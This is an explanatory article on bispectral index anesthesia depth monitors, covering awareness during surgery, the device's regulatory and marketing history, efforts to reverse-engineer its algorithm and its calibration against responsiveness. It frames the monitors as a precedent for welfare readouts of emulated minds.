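# Anesthesia depth monitors and awareness during surgery: how a trusted brain readout misses conscious patients, and what follows for emulated minds

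## General anesthesia, paralysis and the monitors meant to detect awareness

General anesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a patient is unconscious, feels no pain, does not move and forms no memory of the operation. Anesthesiologists long judged this by watching the patient's body. Since the mid-1990s, many have also used a depth monitor, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the forehead and converts it into an index of how deeply the patient is anesthetized. The most widely used index, the bispectral index (BIS), runs from 0 (no detectable electrical activity) to 100 (fully awake), and the usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. Some patients have woken during an operation while their BIS was in that range and remembered it afterward, as happened in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index* (2008), a trial with 2,000 surgical patients.

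The monitors are also relevant to whole-brain emulations, which would be software that reproduces the functioning of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but anyone who did might want a welfare readout, a measure that a program computes from the mind's internal states and that people take to show how well or badly the mind is doing. Depth monitors are a precedent because they infer a mind's condition from its physical activity. They have been used in operating rooms for about thirty years, and most patients can answer questions afterwards, so at least some of the monitors' errors have been discovered.

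### Four aims and the drugs that serve them

Anesthesiologists define general anesthesia as a combination of hypnosis (their word for unconsciousness), analgesia (pain relief), amnesia and immobility (Lersch, Zingg and colleagues, 2023, *Das prozessierte EEG zur personalisierten Dosierung von Anästhetika während Allgemeinanästhesie*). According to the same paper, depth monitors measure only hypnosis, though pain can disturb the reading when pain relief is inadequate.

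A hypnotic takes away consciousness. It is either a liquid injected into a vein, such as propofol, or a volatile agent inhaled as a gas, such as sevoflurane. An opioid such as fentanyl dulls pain. A neuromuscular blocker paralyzes the muscles, which makes it easier to pass a breathing tube and, in abdominal surgery, to reach the organs. Amnesia usually needs no separate drug. As the WFSA, the world federation of anesthesiologists' societies, notes in its tutorial on the BIS, hypnotics tend to prevent memory at lower doses than they need to take away consciousness.

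The aims of general anesthesia also depend on different parts of the nervous system. Musizza and Ribaric (2010), in *Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia*, associate loss of consciousness with the cerebral cortex, loss of memory with the limbic system, and immobility and pain relief with the spinal cord. So a patient can be motionless but awake. A patient can also be awake and not remember it later, if the dose of hypnotic is high enough to block memory but too low to cause unconsciousness. According to Musizza and Ribaric, patients go from conscious to unconscious within less than a 1.6-fold change in the concentration of any one anesthetic, which leaves little margin for error. Patients also differ in how much they need.

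### How paralysis hides a conscious patient

Neuromuscular blockers act where nerves meet muscles. They leave the brain alone, and with it consciousness and sensation.

Suppose a patient has had a full dose of blocker and the vaporizer supplying her anesthetic gas runs empty without anyone noticing. Over some minutes, she wakes. If her muscles worked, the staff would probably notice quickly, because she would stir, breathe faster or try to speak. But she is paralyzed, a ventilator sets her breathing, and the surgeon expects her to be still. The WFSA dates serious concern about awareness to the arrival of curare, the first of these drugs, and warns that blockers may eliminate the movements that would have revealed an underdose.

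A paralyzed patient can show only involuntary signs of awareness: a fast pulse, high blood pressure, tears and sweating. These signs are unreliable. Many surgical patients take drugs that act on heart rate and blood pressure, and Musizza and Ribaric point out that these drugs often weaken the signs, so a conscious patient can show no rise in blood pressure. An unconscious patient can show one because, as Lersch and colleagues explain, the spinal cord mediates most movements and autonomic reactions (such as changes in pulse and blood pressure) to surgical incision. Anesthesiologists still use these signs. Romagnoli, Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive technology for brain monitoring*, call it a paradox that a specialty whose drugs act mainly on the nervous system still sets its doses by circulatory signs.

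Omitting the neuromuscular blocker reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Musizza and Ribaric cite reports of awareness in patients who had surgery without one, but describe such cases as very rare and very rarely unpleasant. One plausible reason is that staff notice when a patient moves and give more anesthetic.

### Awareness, with and without memory

The word "awareness" covers several things that the evidence on depth monitors requires us to keep apart.

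Awareness with recall is consciousness during intended general anesthesia that the patient remembers afterwards. This is what most people mean by waking up during surgery, and what the large trials count. Connected consciousness is any experience of the outside world during intended general anesthesia, whether or not the patient remembers it. A patient who hears the surgeon talking and feels the incision, but remembers neither an hour later, had connected consciousness without recall. Disconnected consciousness is experience without that link to the surroundings, usually dreaming, such as a dream about a beach under propofol.

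Researchers have observed connected consciousness without recall in patients under general anesthesia. Musizza and Ribaric report that some patients can hold a conversation by hand signals and afterwards deny ever having been awake. Investigators communicate with these patients using the isolated forearm technique, in which a cuff keeps the paralyzing drug out of one arm so that the hand can still respond to commands. Almost nobody uses this technique in daily practice, where the usual evidence of awareness is what the patient reports later.

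Investigators collect it with the Brice interview, a short structured interview first published in 1970 and named after its lead author. The interviewer asks for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep and the first thing on waking, then whether the patient remembers anything in between, whether there were dreams, and what was the most unpleasant part of the operation. None of these questions suggests that anything went wrong, and the first two help to separate memories of surgery from memories of the recovery room. Researchers often repeat the interview over the following days or weeks, since some memories surface late, and then have a panel judge whether each account amounts to definite awareness, possible awareness or neither. The WFSA describes the modified version now in use as more sensitive than other methods. But because the interview relies on memory, a patient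 who was awake and in pain for ten minutes and then forgot it is still counted as a successful anesthetic.

Nearly all figures for the incidence of awareness measure recall. The usual figure is 1 to 2 cases per 1,000 general anesthetics. Musizza and Ribaric put the rate in unselected patients at 1 to 2 percent in the 1980s, so it had fallen roughly tenfold by the time they wrote. Rates are still well above average among patients having heart surgery or an emergency operation, women having a cesarean section under general anesthesia, people who regularly take sedatives or drink heavily, and anyone who has been aware under anesthesia before. In B-Aware, a trial of high-risk patients, 11 of those who had routine care without a BIS monitor (0.91 percent) reported awareness.

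The main cause of awareness is too little anesthetic for the procedure. The anesthesiologist may give too low a dose, the equipment may fail, or the patient may need more than anyone realized. The WFSA also includes patients who are too ill to tolerate an adequate dose. These cases are the hardest, because the anesthesiologist may be underdosing on purpose to maintain circulation. The WFSA reports that 43 percent of patients who remember being awake develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

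### Measuring the dose and measuring the brain

An anesthesiologist who does not trust pulse and blood pressure can measure how much drug the patient is getting or try to measure its effect.

The dose of an inhaled anesthetic is easy to track. A sensor in the breathing circuit measures the concentration of anesthetic gas at the end of each exhaled breath, called the end-tidal concentration, which is used to estimate the dose reaching the brain. Gases differ greatly in strength, so anesthesiologists express the dose in units of minimum alveolar concentration (MAC). One MAC is the concentration at which half of patients do not move in response to a surgical incision. For sevoflurane in a middle-aged adult, one MAC is about 2 percent of the gas in the lungs, so a reading of 1 percent is about 0.5 MAC. Musizza and Ribaric report a general belief that awareness will not occur at 0.5 MAC or above,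 and say that most anesthesiologists follow this rule.

The rule uses MAC as a guide to consciousness, but MAC is defined by immobility, and movement in response to an incision depends largely on the spinal cord. The rule is justified by experience with patients, not by the definition of MAC. MAC also measures the drug's concentration rather than its effect, as Musizza and Ribaric stress, so it cannot show that a particular patient needs more than most. Propofol is harder to monitor because there is no routine breath measurement, and an infusion pump can only calculate the expected concentration.

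The electroencephalogram (EEG) attempts to measure an anesthetic's effect. It records voltage from the scalp, produced mainly by the cortex, and under most anesthetics its fast, shallow waves give way to slow, tall ones. The signal is about a tenth of a millivolt. Muscles also produce voltage, which is recorded as an electromyogram (EMG). Romagnoli and colleagues report that muscle activity on the scalp can reach 10 millivolts, a hundred times the size of the EEG, and the two overlap at higher frequencies. An electrode on the forehead picks up both. Romagnoli and colleagues class the EMG as contamination that can push a depth index up, but they also note that a burst of it may mean the patient is rousing. A monitor that responds to muscle may therefore detect a rousing patient from muscle activity rather than from the cortex, and a paralyzing drug removes that activity.

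### How the BIS came to be trusted

Lersch and colleagues trace the idea of judging anesthesia from the EEG to 1937, when observers saw characteristic changes in the EEG under chloroform and proposed using the recording to gauge depth. But reading raw waves takes training, and recording them in an operating room was awkward. Aspect Medical Systems, a Massachusetts company, addressed both problems with the BIS. Its developers fitted the proprietary formula behind the BIS to recordings from people under various anesthetics.

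The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first BIS monitors on October 8, 1996, through substantial equivalence, a route that lets a maker avoid the fuller premarket approval process by showing that its device is comparable to one already legally on sale. The FDA allowed only the modest claim that the index could serve as "an aid in monitoring the effects of certain anesthetic agents", according to Innolitics' *A-1000 EEG MONITOR AND A-1050 EEG MONITOR* (1996), a consultancy's copy of the public record. The company's summary did not address awareness and contained no clinical data, only a reference to a manuscript in preparation about faster recovery from anesthesia.

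In a 1997 press release, *Wake up during surgery chances are reduced*, University of Washington staff credited the monitor with an "ability to reduce intraoperative awareness", six years before the FDA allowed the manufacturer to make a similar claim.

In October 2003, the FDA allowed a new indication for the BIS. Innolitics' *MODIFICATION TO EEG MONITOR WITH BIS, MODEL A-2000* (2003) reproduces the wording, which says that using the BIS to guide anesthesia "may be associated with the reduction of the incidence of awareness with recall" in adults. Aspect said in its application that it had made no changes to the monitor. It relied on new evidence, chiefly B-Aware, which found 82 percent less awareness than with routine care, and Safe-II, a before-and-after comparison that found 78 percent less than in earlier patients. The company also cited AIM, a survey of 19,576 patients in seven US hospitals,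 which had found the familiar rate of 1 to 2 cases per 1,000. At 20 million anesthetics a year, that rate implied 20,000 to 40,000 cases, and Aspect told the FDA that its monitor could prevent about 80 percent of them.

Healio (2003) reported that Aspect had sponsored both B-Aware and AIM. Sponsorship does not make the results wrong, and the choice of control patients is a larger limitation. These patients had routine care or had been treated at the hospital in earlier years, so the results left open whether the index works better than an alarm on the gas monitor that most operating rooms already have. A fall in recall also could not show that the index tracks consciousness, because any device that prompts staff to notice an empty vaporizer or give a little more hypnotic would lower recall too.

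The marketing went further than the clearance. Aspect expected the awareness claim to be a competitive advantage, according to The Gray Sheet's *Aspect BIS "Awareness" Indication Supported By Three Studies* (2003). A few months later, *Aspect Medical gets FDA OK for sedated patient monitoring device* (Johns, 2004) quoted Aspect's chief executive, Nassib Chamoun, describing the BIS as "consciousness monitoring technology". Covidien, which bought Aspect in 2009, used much the same phrase in a brochure and called the BIS the only such system proven to help reduce awareness with recall. In a 2007 announcement to investors, however, Aspect listed cases of awareness during BIS monitoring among the things that could limit its sales.

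Professional bodies were slower to commit themselves. The American Society of Anesthesiologists circulated a draft advisory on awareness and brain monitors in July 2005, according to BioSpace's *American Society of Anesthesiologists Releases Documents to Members Regarding Intraoperative Awareness* (2005). The final version did not endorse the monitors for routine use and left the choice to the anesthesiologist in each case. Two large trials then compared the BIS with gas monitoring and found no advantage for the BIS. After the second, in 2011, its investigators Michael Avidan and Alex Evers said in Washington University School of Medicine's *Preventing memory of surgery* that hospitals should re-examine their widespread use of the BIS. For a while, guidance focused on patients for whom gas monitoring is no help. In 2015 the anesthetists' association of Great Britain and Ireland recommended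 a depth monitor for people who receive an intravenous anesthetic together with a neuromuscular blocker.

The FDA has since narrowed its wording too. When it cleared a new BIS monitor in February 2024, it limited the indication for a possible reduction in awareness to propofol anesthesia (Innolitics, *BIS™ Advance Monitoring System*, 2024). The previous model's clearance had covered general anesthesia and sedation in adults without that restriction. The algorithm that calculates the number did not change. Medtronic, the current owner, now markets the device mainly for other benefits. Its brochure, *BIS™ Advance monitor*, emphasizes faster waking and less delirium after surgery, and the small print advises against relying on the BIS alone to manage an anesthetic.

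Professional opinion favors brain monitoring more than it did in 2005, though largely for a different purpose. Berger-Estilita, Baron Shahaf and colleagues (2026) report in *Consensus document on electroencephalography education in anaesthesiology* that clinical attention has shifted from preventing awareness to avoiding overdose, which may contribute to delirium and lasting cognitive decline, especially in vulnerable patients. They write that professional societies now advocate EEG monitoring as a routine part of general anesthesia and encourage clinicians to learn to read the raw waves instead of relying on the index. Romagnoli and colleagues, one of whom is a medical director at the rival monitor maker Masimo, still list both awareness and overdose as reasons that expert guidelines give for using these devices. It is less clear how far practice has followed. Lersch and colleagues wrote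 in 2023 that EEG-guided anesthesia had become standard monitoring, but the 2026 consensus document, which Lersch co-wrote, calls routine brain monitoring underused.

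## How the bispectral index turns an EEG into a number

A BIS monitor reduces the EEG to a number in a fixed series of steps. The software discards stretches of signal that look contaminated and cuts the rest into short pieces. It measures how much activity each piece contains at each frequency and condenses these measurements into a few values called subparameters. Then it combines the subparameters, using weights that change with the apparent depth of anesthesia, and smooths the result.

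The manufacturer has published this outline but not the weights, the rules for switching between them or all of the formulas. Researchers have worked out much of the rest, some by fitting models to the monitor's output and one by extracting the software from a monitor.

### From the forehead to a frequency spectrum

A disposable adhesive strip of electrodes records the signal. *Trance states during a mind–body intervention monitored by BIS* (2026) describes the placement: one electrode at the center of the forehead just above the bridge of the nose, two above the left eyebrow and one near the outer edge of the eye. The electrodes are close to the frontal lobes, so the monitor records little directly from the rest of the cortex. They are also on top of the muscles that wrinkle the forehead and close the eyes.

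The software then tries to remove artifacts, which are voltages that do not come from the brain. *Hybrid Intelligent System to Perform Fault Detection on BIS Sensor During Surgeries* (2017) lists poor skin contact, muscle activity, head movement, sustained eye movements, a misplaced sensor and electrical interference as possible causes, and says the monitor detects only some of them. In *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019) cite reports of pacemakers, heart-lung machines and forced-air warmers distorting the reading.

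The monitor displays a signal quality index from 0 to 100 that rates how clean the recent signal has been. Humphreys (2024), in *Making processed EEG work in perioperative practice*, a talk for anesthesiologists, recommends a value of at least 80 and says that below 20 the monitor will not calculate a BIS. A high value means only that the signal passed the monitor's own checks, and any artifact they missed is processed as EEG in the next step.

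Next, the software divides the signal into short epochs. Lee and colleagues, who rebuilt this stage from exported recordings, used two-second epochs starting half a second apart. They tapered the ends of each epoch because an abrupt cut creates frequencies that were not in the signal. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a complicated wave into simple waves of different frequencies. A two-second epoch can separate frequencies half a hertz apart. To match the monitor's default settings, they combined the 57 epochs that fit into the last 30 seconds.

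The Fourier transform gives the strength of each simple wave and its phase, which is the point it has reached in its cycle. An ordinary power spectrum keeps the strengths and drops the phases. Bispectral analysis, after which the index is named, uses both. For any two frequencies f1 and f2, it compares the waves at those frequencies with the wave at their sum. *Evolution of Electroencephalogram Signal Analysis Techniques during Anesthesia* (2013) gives the formula:

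B(f1, f2) = X(f1) × X(f2) × X*(f1 + f2)

Here X(f) is the Fourier transform at frequency f, a complex number that gives the strength and phase. The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the phase.

Suppose an EEG contains waves at 10 and 12 Hz. If a process in the brain combines them, it also produces a wave at 22 Hz whose phase depends on theirs. The product used to calculate the bispectrum then has the same phase in every epoch, so its average over many epochs stays large. If the 22 Hz wave is unrelated to the other two, the product's phase varies at random and the average shrinks toward zero. A large bispectrum is therefore evidence of phase coupling between rhythms. Researchers took such coupling as a possible sign of communication between brain areas, as Lersch and colleagues explain, so it would be natural to look for it in someone losing consciousness.

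### The four subparameters

In the standard account, which the WFSA repeats in its tutorial, the monitor combines four subparameters. Two detect burst suppression, a pattern produced by very deep anesthesia in which bursts of high-voltage activity interrupt stretches of almost flat EEG.

The burst suppression ratio (BSR) is the percentage of roughly the last minute in which the EEG was flat:

BSR = 100 × (seconds of suppression ÷ seconds in the window)

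A stretch of EEG counts as suppressed if the voltage stays within 5 microvolts of zero for at least half a second. The burst suppression ratio (BSR) is the percentage of a recent window that was suppressed. Lee and colleagues give the window as 60 seconds, and Medtronic's *NOT TOO DEEP* gives it as 63. If a patient's EEG suddenly goes flat and stays flat, the BSR reaches 50 percent after about half a minute and 100 percent only after a full minute.

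The QUAZI suppression index is for recordings in which that voltage test fails. A slow drift in the baseline can push a nearly flat EEG past the 5-microvolt limit, so the BSR misses the suppression. QUAZI corrects for the drift using information about waves slower than 1 Hz. The company has not published the QUAZI formula, so Lee and colleagues had to leave it out of their model.

The relative beta ratio compares the power in two frequency bands:

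Relative beta ratio = log10(P(30–47 Hz) ÷ P(11–20 Hz))

P is the power in the band. Because of the logarithm, a ratio of −1 means the slower band has ten times the power of the faster one, and a ratio of 0 means the two bands have equal power.

SyncFastSlow is the only subparameter that uses the bispectrum:

SyncFastSlow = log10(B(0.5–47 Hz) ÷ B(40–47 Hz))

B is the sum of the bispectrum over the band. The value rises when the fastest activity makes up less of the total. Published versions differ on which band goes on top. Lee and colleagues use the form above in their methods, where they cite Ira Rampil's 1998 primer on EEG processing among their sources, but invert the fraction in their discussion. Johnstone, a consultant to Aspect, also uses the form above, with the wider band on top. Inverting the fraction changes only the sign of the result, so both versions contain the same information,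 but anyone who confused them would have the index moving in the wrong direction.

The BIS software combines these values in a weighted sum whose weights change with the depth of anesthesia, because fixed weights would not work at every depth. The EEG slows overall as anesthesia deepens, but Musizza and Ribaric report that most anesthetics also increase activity between 13 and 30 Hz. A monitor that treated all fast activity as wakefulness would show some patients becoming more alert as the drug took effect. In the usual description, the relative beta ratio matters most under light sedation, SyncFastSlow at the depth needed for surgery, and the two suppression measures in very deep anesthesia.

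Averaging over many epochs steadies the number but also delays it. According to Humphreys, the BIS lags 15 to 30 seconds behind the patient's state, and the delay differs between going under and waking up. Even if every other step worked, a patient who woke abruptly would be conscious for a while before the number showed it.

### Inferring the formula from 5,427 patients

Because the weights are secret, an anesthesiologist who sees an implausible BIS cannot trace it to the input that caused it. Researchers have the same problem. More than 3,000 articles had referred to the index by 2020, yet Connor (2022) wrote in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia* that "we do not actually know what we are measuring."

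Lee and colleagues tried to recover the formula by comparing the monitor's inputs with its outputs. They used recordings from ten operating rooms at Seoul National University Hospital, made between June 2016 and August 2017. After excluding short recordings and poor signals, they had 5,427 patients and about 31 million readings, one per second. The median BIS was 42, near the deep end of the target range.

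They first counted how often each BIS value occurred. If the software switches equations at a certain value, the count should change abruptly there. It did at 41, 61 and 78. They added a boundary at 21 from earlier research, which gave them five ranges.

They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no thresholds, to predict the range from the inputs. Most readings during surgery fall near the middle of the scale, so they trained it on a sample with about 1,000 readings for each BIS value. They repeated this ten times on fresh samples and got the same tree with similar thresholds. Finally, they fitted a separate linear equation for each range.

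The model uses the BSR, the relative beta ratio and two values that the monitor reports alongside the BIS. One is the 95 percent spectral edge, the frequency below which 95 percent of the EEG's power between 0.5 and 30 Hz lies. The other is the EMG, which the monitor measures as power between 70 and 110 Hz and reports in decibels, where an extra 10 decibels means ten times the power. Lee and colleagues also calculated SyncFastSlow but left it out of their final model, arguing that the spectral edge follows the BIS more closely.

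The table gives the conditions for each range and the number of BIS points each input adds or subtracts. It omits the constant in each equation.

| BIS range | Conditions | BSR, per percentage point | Spectral edge, per Hz | Relative beta ratio, per unit | EMG, per decibel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–21 | BSR above 49.8% | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 21–41 | EMG below 34.2 dB and edge below 20.2 Hz, with either BSR above 2.1% or edge below 14.8 Hz | −0.42 | 0.91 | 3.06 | 0.04 |
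| 41–61 | EMG below 34.2 dB, edge from 14.8 to 20.2 Hz, BSR no higher than 2.1% | −3.01 | 3.84 | −8.70 | 0.96 |
| 61–78 | EMG at least 34.2 dB or edge at least 20.2 Hz, with relative beta ratio below −0.7 | −1.43 | 2.55 | 4.26 | 0.4 |
| 78–98 | EMG at least 34.2 dB or edge at least 20.2 Hz, with relative beta ratio −0.7 or higher | −1.97 | 0.88 | 7.89 | −0.07 |

Lee and colleagues tested the model on 1,085 patients whose data they had not used to build it. The tree assigned readings to the correct range 86 percent of the time. Half of the predicted values were within 4.1 points of the monitor's. The tree did worst at separating the 21–41 range from the 41–61 range. They suggest this was probably because they had no formula for QUAZI.

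Four points is a good result for a reverse-engineered model, but the model was tested mostly on steady anesthesia. Lee and colleagues left out recordings of 30 minutes or less because rapid changes had spoiled the fit in a pilot study, and they warn that the model may be less accurate while patients are going under or waking up. It is probably least reliable when patients become aware during surgery, because they are also waking up.

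### One reading worked through

In this invented example, a patient has a BSR of 0, a spectral edge of 18 Hz, an EMG of 30 decibels and a relative beta ratio of −1.2, which means that the 11–20 Hz band has about 16 times the power of the 30–47 Hz band. The model only approximates the device.

The BSR is below 49.8 percent, which rules out the lowest range. The EMG is below 34.2 decibels and the spectral edge is below 20.2 Hz, which rules out everything above 61. With no suppression and a spectral edge above 14.8 Hz, the reading belongs in the 41–61 range. The equation for that range has a constant of −57.6:

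BIS = −57.6 − (3.01 × 0) + (3.84 × 18) − (8.70 × −1.2) + (0.96 × 30)

BIS = −57.6 − 0 + 69.1 + 10.4 + 28.8 = 50.7, or about 51

An anesthesiologist would see a number in the middle of the target range and would probably leave the dose alone.

If the spectral edge falls from 18 to 15 Hz while the other inputs stay the same, the model's result drops to about 39, below the range that the equation is supposed to cover. At 14 Hz the tree switches to the equation for 21–41, which gives about 40, so the predicted index rises slightly even though the patient's EEG has slowed further. The real software must have some rule for these boundaries. Lee and colleagues found an excess of readings at exactly 41 and 61, as one would expect if the software held the number at the boundary when an equation overshot it.

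If muscle activity (EMG) rises from 30 to 35 decibels while the EEG inputs stay the same, the tree moves the patient into the 61–78 range, which corresponds to sedation rather than general anesthesia. Lee and colleagues show a real case of this kind, in which a sudden rise in EMG during surgery pushed the BIS above 60.

They also suggest that when a high BIS coincides with an EMG above 34.2 decibels and a spectral edge below 20.2 Hz, clinicians can rule out awareness. Their data cannot support this, because they had no information about whether any patient was conscious. They also say that nobody should use the model to judge a patient's actual state. They showed that muscle activity can account for a high BIS, but muscle activity may also be a sign that the patient is rousing.

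### Reading the software itself

A model can predict the BIS without SyncFastSlow even if the monitor uses it, because different formulas can give similar results. Settling the question required reading the monitor's software.

The anesthesiologist Christopher Connor bought a second-hand A-2000, an older BIS monitor, and took it apart. *A Forensic Disassembly of the BIS Monitor* (Connor, 2020) describes how he copied the software from the circuit board through debugging connections that the original engineers had left in place. The copy was in machine code, the raw instructions for the processor, so he traced the values that the monitor sends out through its data port back to the instructions that calculate them. He noted that key patents had expired and urged the manufacturer to release the original software so that research on the BIS would have a firm theoretical basis.

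He also found a bug, which affects the spectral edge when the EEG is perfectly flat. According to Humphreys, three minutes of flat EEG makes the monitor report a spectral edge of 30 Hz, the top of its range. Taken alone, that value would suggest a brain full of fast activity when there is none. The bug probably does not affect the BIS itself, because at that depth the software calculates the index from suppression alone. Humphreys gives the relation as

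BIS = 50 − BSR ÷ 2

for a BSR of at least 50 percent, so a completely flat EEG scores 0. The equation that Lee and colleagues fitted for this range also gives a value close to 0 for a flat EEG. At a BSR of 60 percent it gives 17 instead of 20, a discrepancy that could come from their having studied a newer monitor.

Connor next built an emulator, a program that runs the monitor's machine code on an ordinary computer and can calculate a BIS from any suitable EEG recording. When the recordings contained added white noise (random voltage spread evenly across all frequencies), the BIS values rose and varied less.

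The emulator reproduced the calculation but didn't show how it worked. For his 2022 paper, Connor ran EEGs from 12 surgical patients through the code while tracking which parts of it were active, and rewrote the code in a readable programming language. The output of this version, ibis, was almost identical to the monitor's, with a correlation of 0.997 and a mean difference of a quarter of a point. He then simplified ibis into openibis, which is only 64 lines long and much easier to understand, but less exact. Its output had a correlation of 0.94 with the monitor's and differed from it by 2.6 ± 12 points. The whole target range is 20 points wide, so openibis is too inexact to replace the monitor for an individual patient, but it is accurate enough to show how the calculation works.

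Connor concluded that the BIS "does not appear to depend on a bispectral index at all", which contradicts review articles that the field had treated as authoritative. The most important parts of the calculation rely on the low-gamma band, which Lersch and colleagues give as 40 to 47 Hz. They say the other main component is burst suppression.

Humphreys, drawing on Connor's work, describes the calculation as a mixture of three scores. The score for general anesthesia compares the power between 40 and 47 Hz with the power across the whole spectrum. The score for sedation compares the 30–47 Hz band with the 11–20 Hz band, and the third score measures burst suppression. The standard account uses the same frequency bands for SyncFastSlow and the relative beta ratio, but here the 40–47 Hz comparison uses ordinary power, with no information about phase. The code therefore gives little support to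 the idea that the monitor measures how brain rhythms interact, at least in the model Connor examined.

Humphreys also says that the lowest of the three scores generally determines the BIS. If so, one misleadingly low score is enough to produce a low BIS, even if the other two are high. Because the index relies on 40–47 Hz, it is also sensitive to muscle activity, which overlaps the EEG in that band. Lersch and colleagues say this is why the BIS rises with muscle activity and falls after a neuromuscular blocker.

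Connor's evidence about the formula is stronger than Lee and colleagues' because he worked from the instructions that the monitor executes. Its main weakness is that it comes from one older model. The manufacturer has revised the software over the years, and Lee and colleagues studied monitors running version 4.1, which dates from 2004. Twelve patients may also have been too few to trigger every part of the code, although that matters less for steps that run on every reading.

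Other researchers have begun to use the recovered software. *The relationship of bispectral index values to conscious state* used openibis to calculate BIS values from 1,381 EEG recordings of 70 volunteers sedated with propofol or dexmedetomidine. In *Developing an EEG-based model to predict awakening after cardiac arrest*, Snider, Molyneaux and colleagues fed the software's subparameters into a neural network to predict which comatose patients would recover consciousness. In *OpenBSR*, Connor (2025) added an open algorithm for measuring burst suppression, whose results agree with the monitor's. Yet the 2026 trance study still describes the way the BIS combines bispectral analysis with other methods as unknown to anyone outside the company.

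## What the index was calibrated against, and where the calibration fails

Aspect's developers chose the weights in the BIS formula by statistical fitting. They used a large set of EEG recordings, each paired with a note of how the person was behaving at the time, and selected the weights that best predicted the notes. They used behavior as a proxy for consciousness because nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly. If behavior is systematically misleading about consciousness in some situation, the index will be misleading in the same way.

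### From movement at incision to response to command

Researchers first judged the index by how well it predicted whether patients would move when the surgeon made the first cut, the same response used to define MAC. Movement is easy to observe, but it turned out to be a poor substitute for consciousness. *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory* (1997), the main calibration study, describes how, in a large trial at several hospitals, opioids kept patients still at doses that had little effect on the EEG. Of two patients with similar brain activity, the one given more opioid would be less likely to move, because the drug had weakened a reflex that does not depend on the cortex.

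The developers calibrated the index against sedation scores, which rate how readily a person responds. For version 3.0, they selected 215 cases from a collection of more than 600. These cases provided 1,223 stretches of EEG, each 100 seconds long and paired with a score. The people recorded had received propofol, isoflurane, midazolam or thiopental, with varying amounts of opioid and nitrous oxide. The developers used a third of the cases to find the EEG features that best predicted the score, tried candidate formulas on another third, and kept the rest for a final evaluation. They fitted the model only to clean EEG without burst suppression, though they later ran the finished index on more than 1,000 hours of recordings of all kinds.

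### The volunteer study

Seventy of the 215 cases came from the 1997 study itself, which enrolled 72 healthy, paid volunteers at four sites. Each volunteer received one drug: propofol, the gas isoflurane, the sedative midazolam or the opioid alfentanil. The investigators raised the concentration in steps and then lowered it, so that most of the people on propofol or isoflurane lost and regained responsiveness at least twice. None of the volunteers had surgery or received a neuromuscular blocker.

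At each step, the investigators noted the BIS, showed or read the volunteer a picture or word to remember, and tested responsiveness. They first spoke in a normal voice and, if the volunteer did not respond, went on to shaking the volunteer and squeezing the trapezius muscle at the shoulder. Only volunteers who responded to voice counted as conscious, so those who stirred only when shaken counted as unconscious.

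None of the volunteers on alfentanil lost consciousness by this test, so the investigators left them out of the pooled analysis. For the other three drugs combined, half of the volunteers were unconscious at a BIS of 67 and 95 percent at a BIS of 50. (The body of the paper gives 65 and 51, a difference too small to matter here.) Memory failed at higher BIS values than consciousness did. The chance that a volunteer would remember nothing of the picture or word was 50 percent at a BIS of 86 and 95 percent at 64.

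These figures are enough for a rough estimate across the target range used in surgery, 40 to 60. The investigators fitted a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for a yes-or-no outcome, and two points determine such a curve. It implies that about a quarter of the volunteers would still have responded to a voice at a BIS of 60, and fewer than 1 in 100 at 40. Surgical patients usually also receive an opioid and are being cut, so these fractions may not apply to them. But the odds of being awake clearly differ greatly within the target range.

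The study's measure of fit was prediction probability (Pk). Take two readings at random, one from a conscious volunteer and one from an unconscious volunteer. Pk is the probability that the conscious volunteer has the higher BIS, with a tie counting as half:

Pk = (C + T ÷ 2) ÷ (C + D + T)

C is the number of such pairs the index orders correctly, D is the number it orders incorrectly, and T is the number of ties. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect index would score 1. The BIS scored between 0.885 (midazolam) and 0.976 (propofol), so it misordered roughly one pair in nine with midazolam and one in forty with propofol.

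A Pk of 0.976 is a good result, but it does not mean that a reading below 60 is right 97.6 percent of the time, because Pk measures how well an index ranks people and does not depend on any cutoff. It also does not show that the index beats simpler measures. In the same study, the BIS correlated with responsiveness better than the measured blood concentration of propofol did (0.883 against 0.778, ignoring the sign), but for isoflurane and midazolam it did no better than the concentration.

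The investigators acknowledged that they had tested version 3.0 partly on data used to build it, but noted that the older version, which ran live during the study, had correlated with responsiveness about as well. Their decision to exclude some readings may matter more for surgery. Testing sometimes roused the volunteers, and the investigators excluded readings taken after that because the drug level no longer matched the person's state. This makes sense in a study of drug effects, but it also removed moments that resemble an incision, when a stimulus wakes someone whose dose has not changed.

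Later work found more overlap between responders and nonresponders. *Bispectral Index Monitoring during Sedation* covered 66 patients who were sedated for surgery under local or regional anesthesia. The mean BIS was 86 ± 10 in patients who responded to voice and 74 ± 14 in those who did not, so a reading of 80 could easily have come from either group.

### Unresponsive patients who are conscious

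Even a perfect fit to these scores would have made the BIS an index of responsiveness. *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness* (Sanders, Tononi and colleagues, 2012) argues that responsiveness is different from consciousness, which it defines as subjective experience. Dreamers are disconnected from the outside world and do not respond, but they still have experiences, so a lack of response cannot establish a lack of experience. The paper therefore treats consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness as separate properties. It describes a key goal of anesthesia as preventing the experience of surgery, which a drug can do by abolishing consciousness or by disconnecting it from the outside world.

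Experiments with volunteers suggest that people can be conscious while unresponsive. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, investigators gave 39 healthy men propofol or dexmedetomidine (a sedative) until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. Most reported experiences from the unresponsive period, and the investigators concluded that unresponsiveness "rarely denoted unconsciousness". The interviews cannot rule out that some of those experiences arose during the awakening. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* found very similar reports after drug-induced unresponsiveness and after sleep, but noted that the doses corresponded to moderate sedation, not surgical anesthesia.

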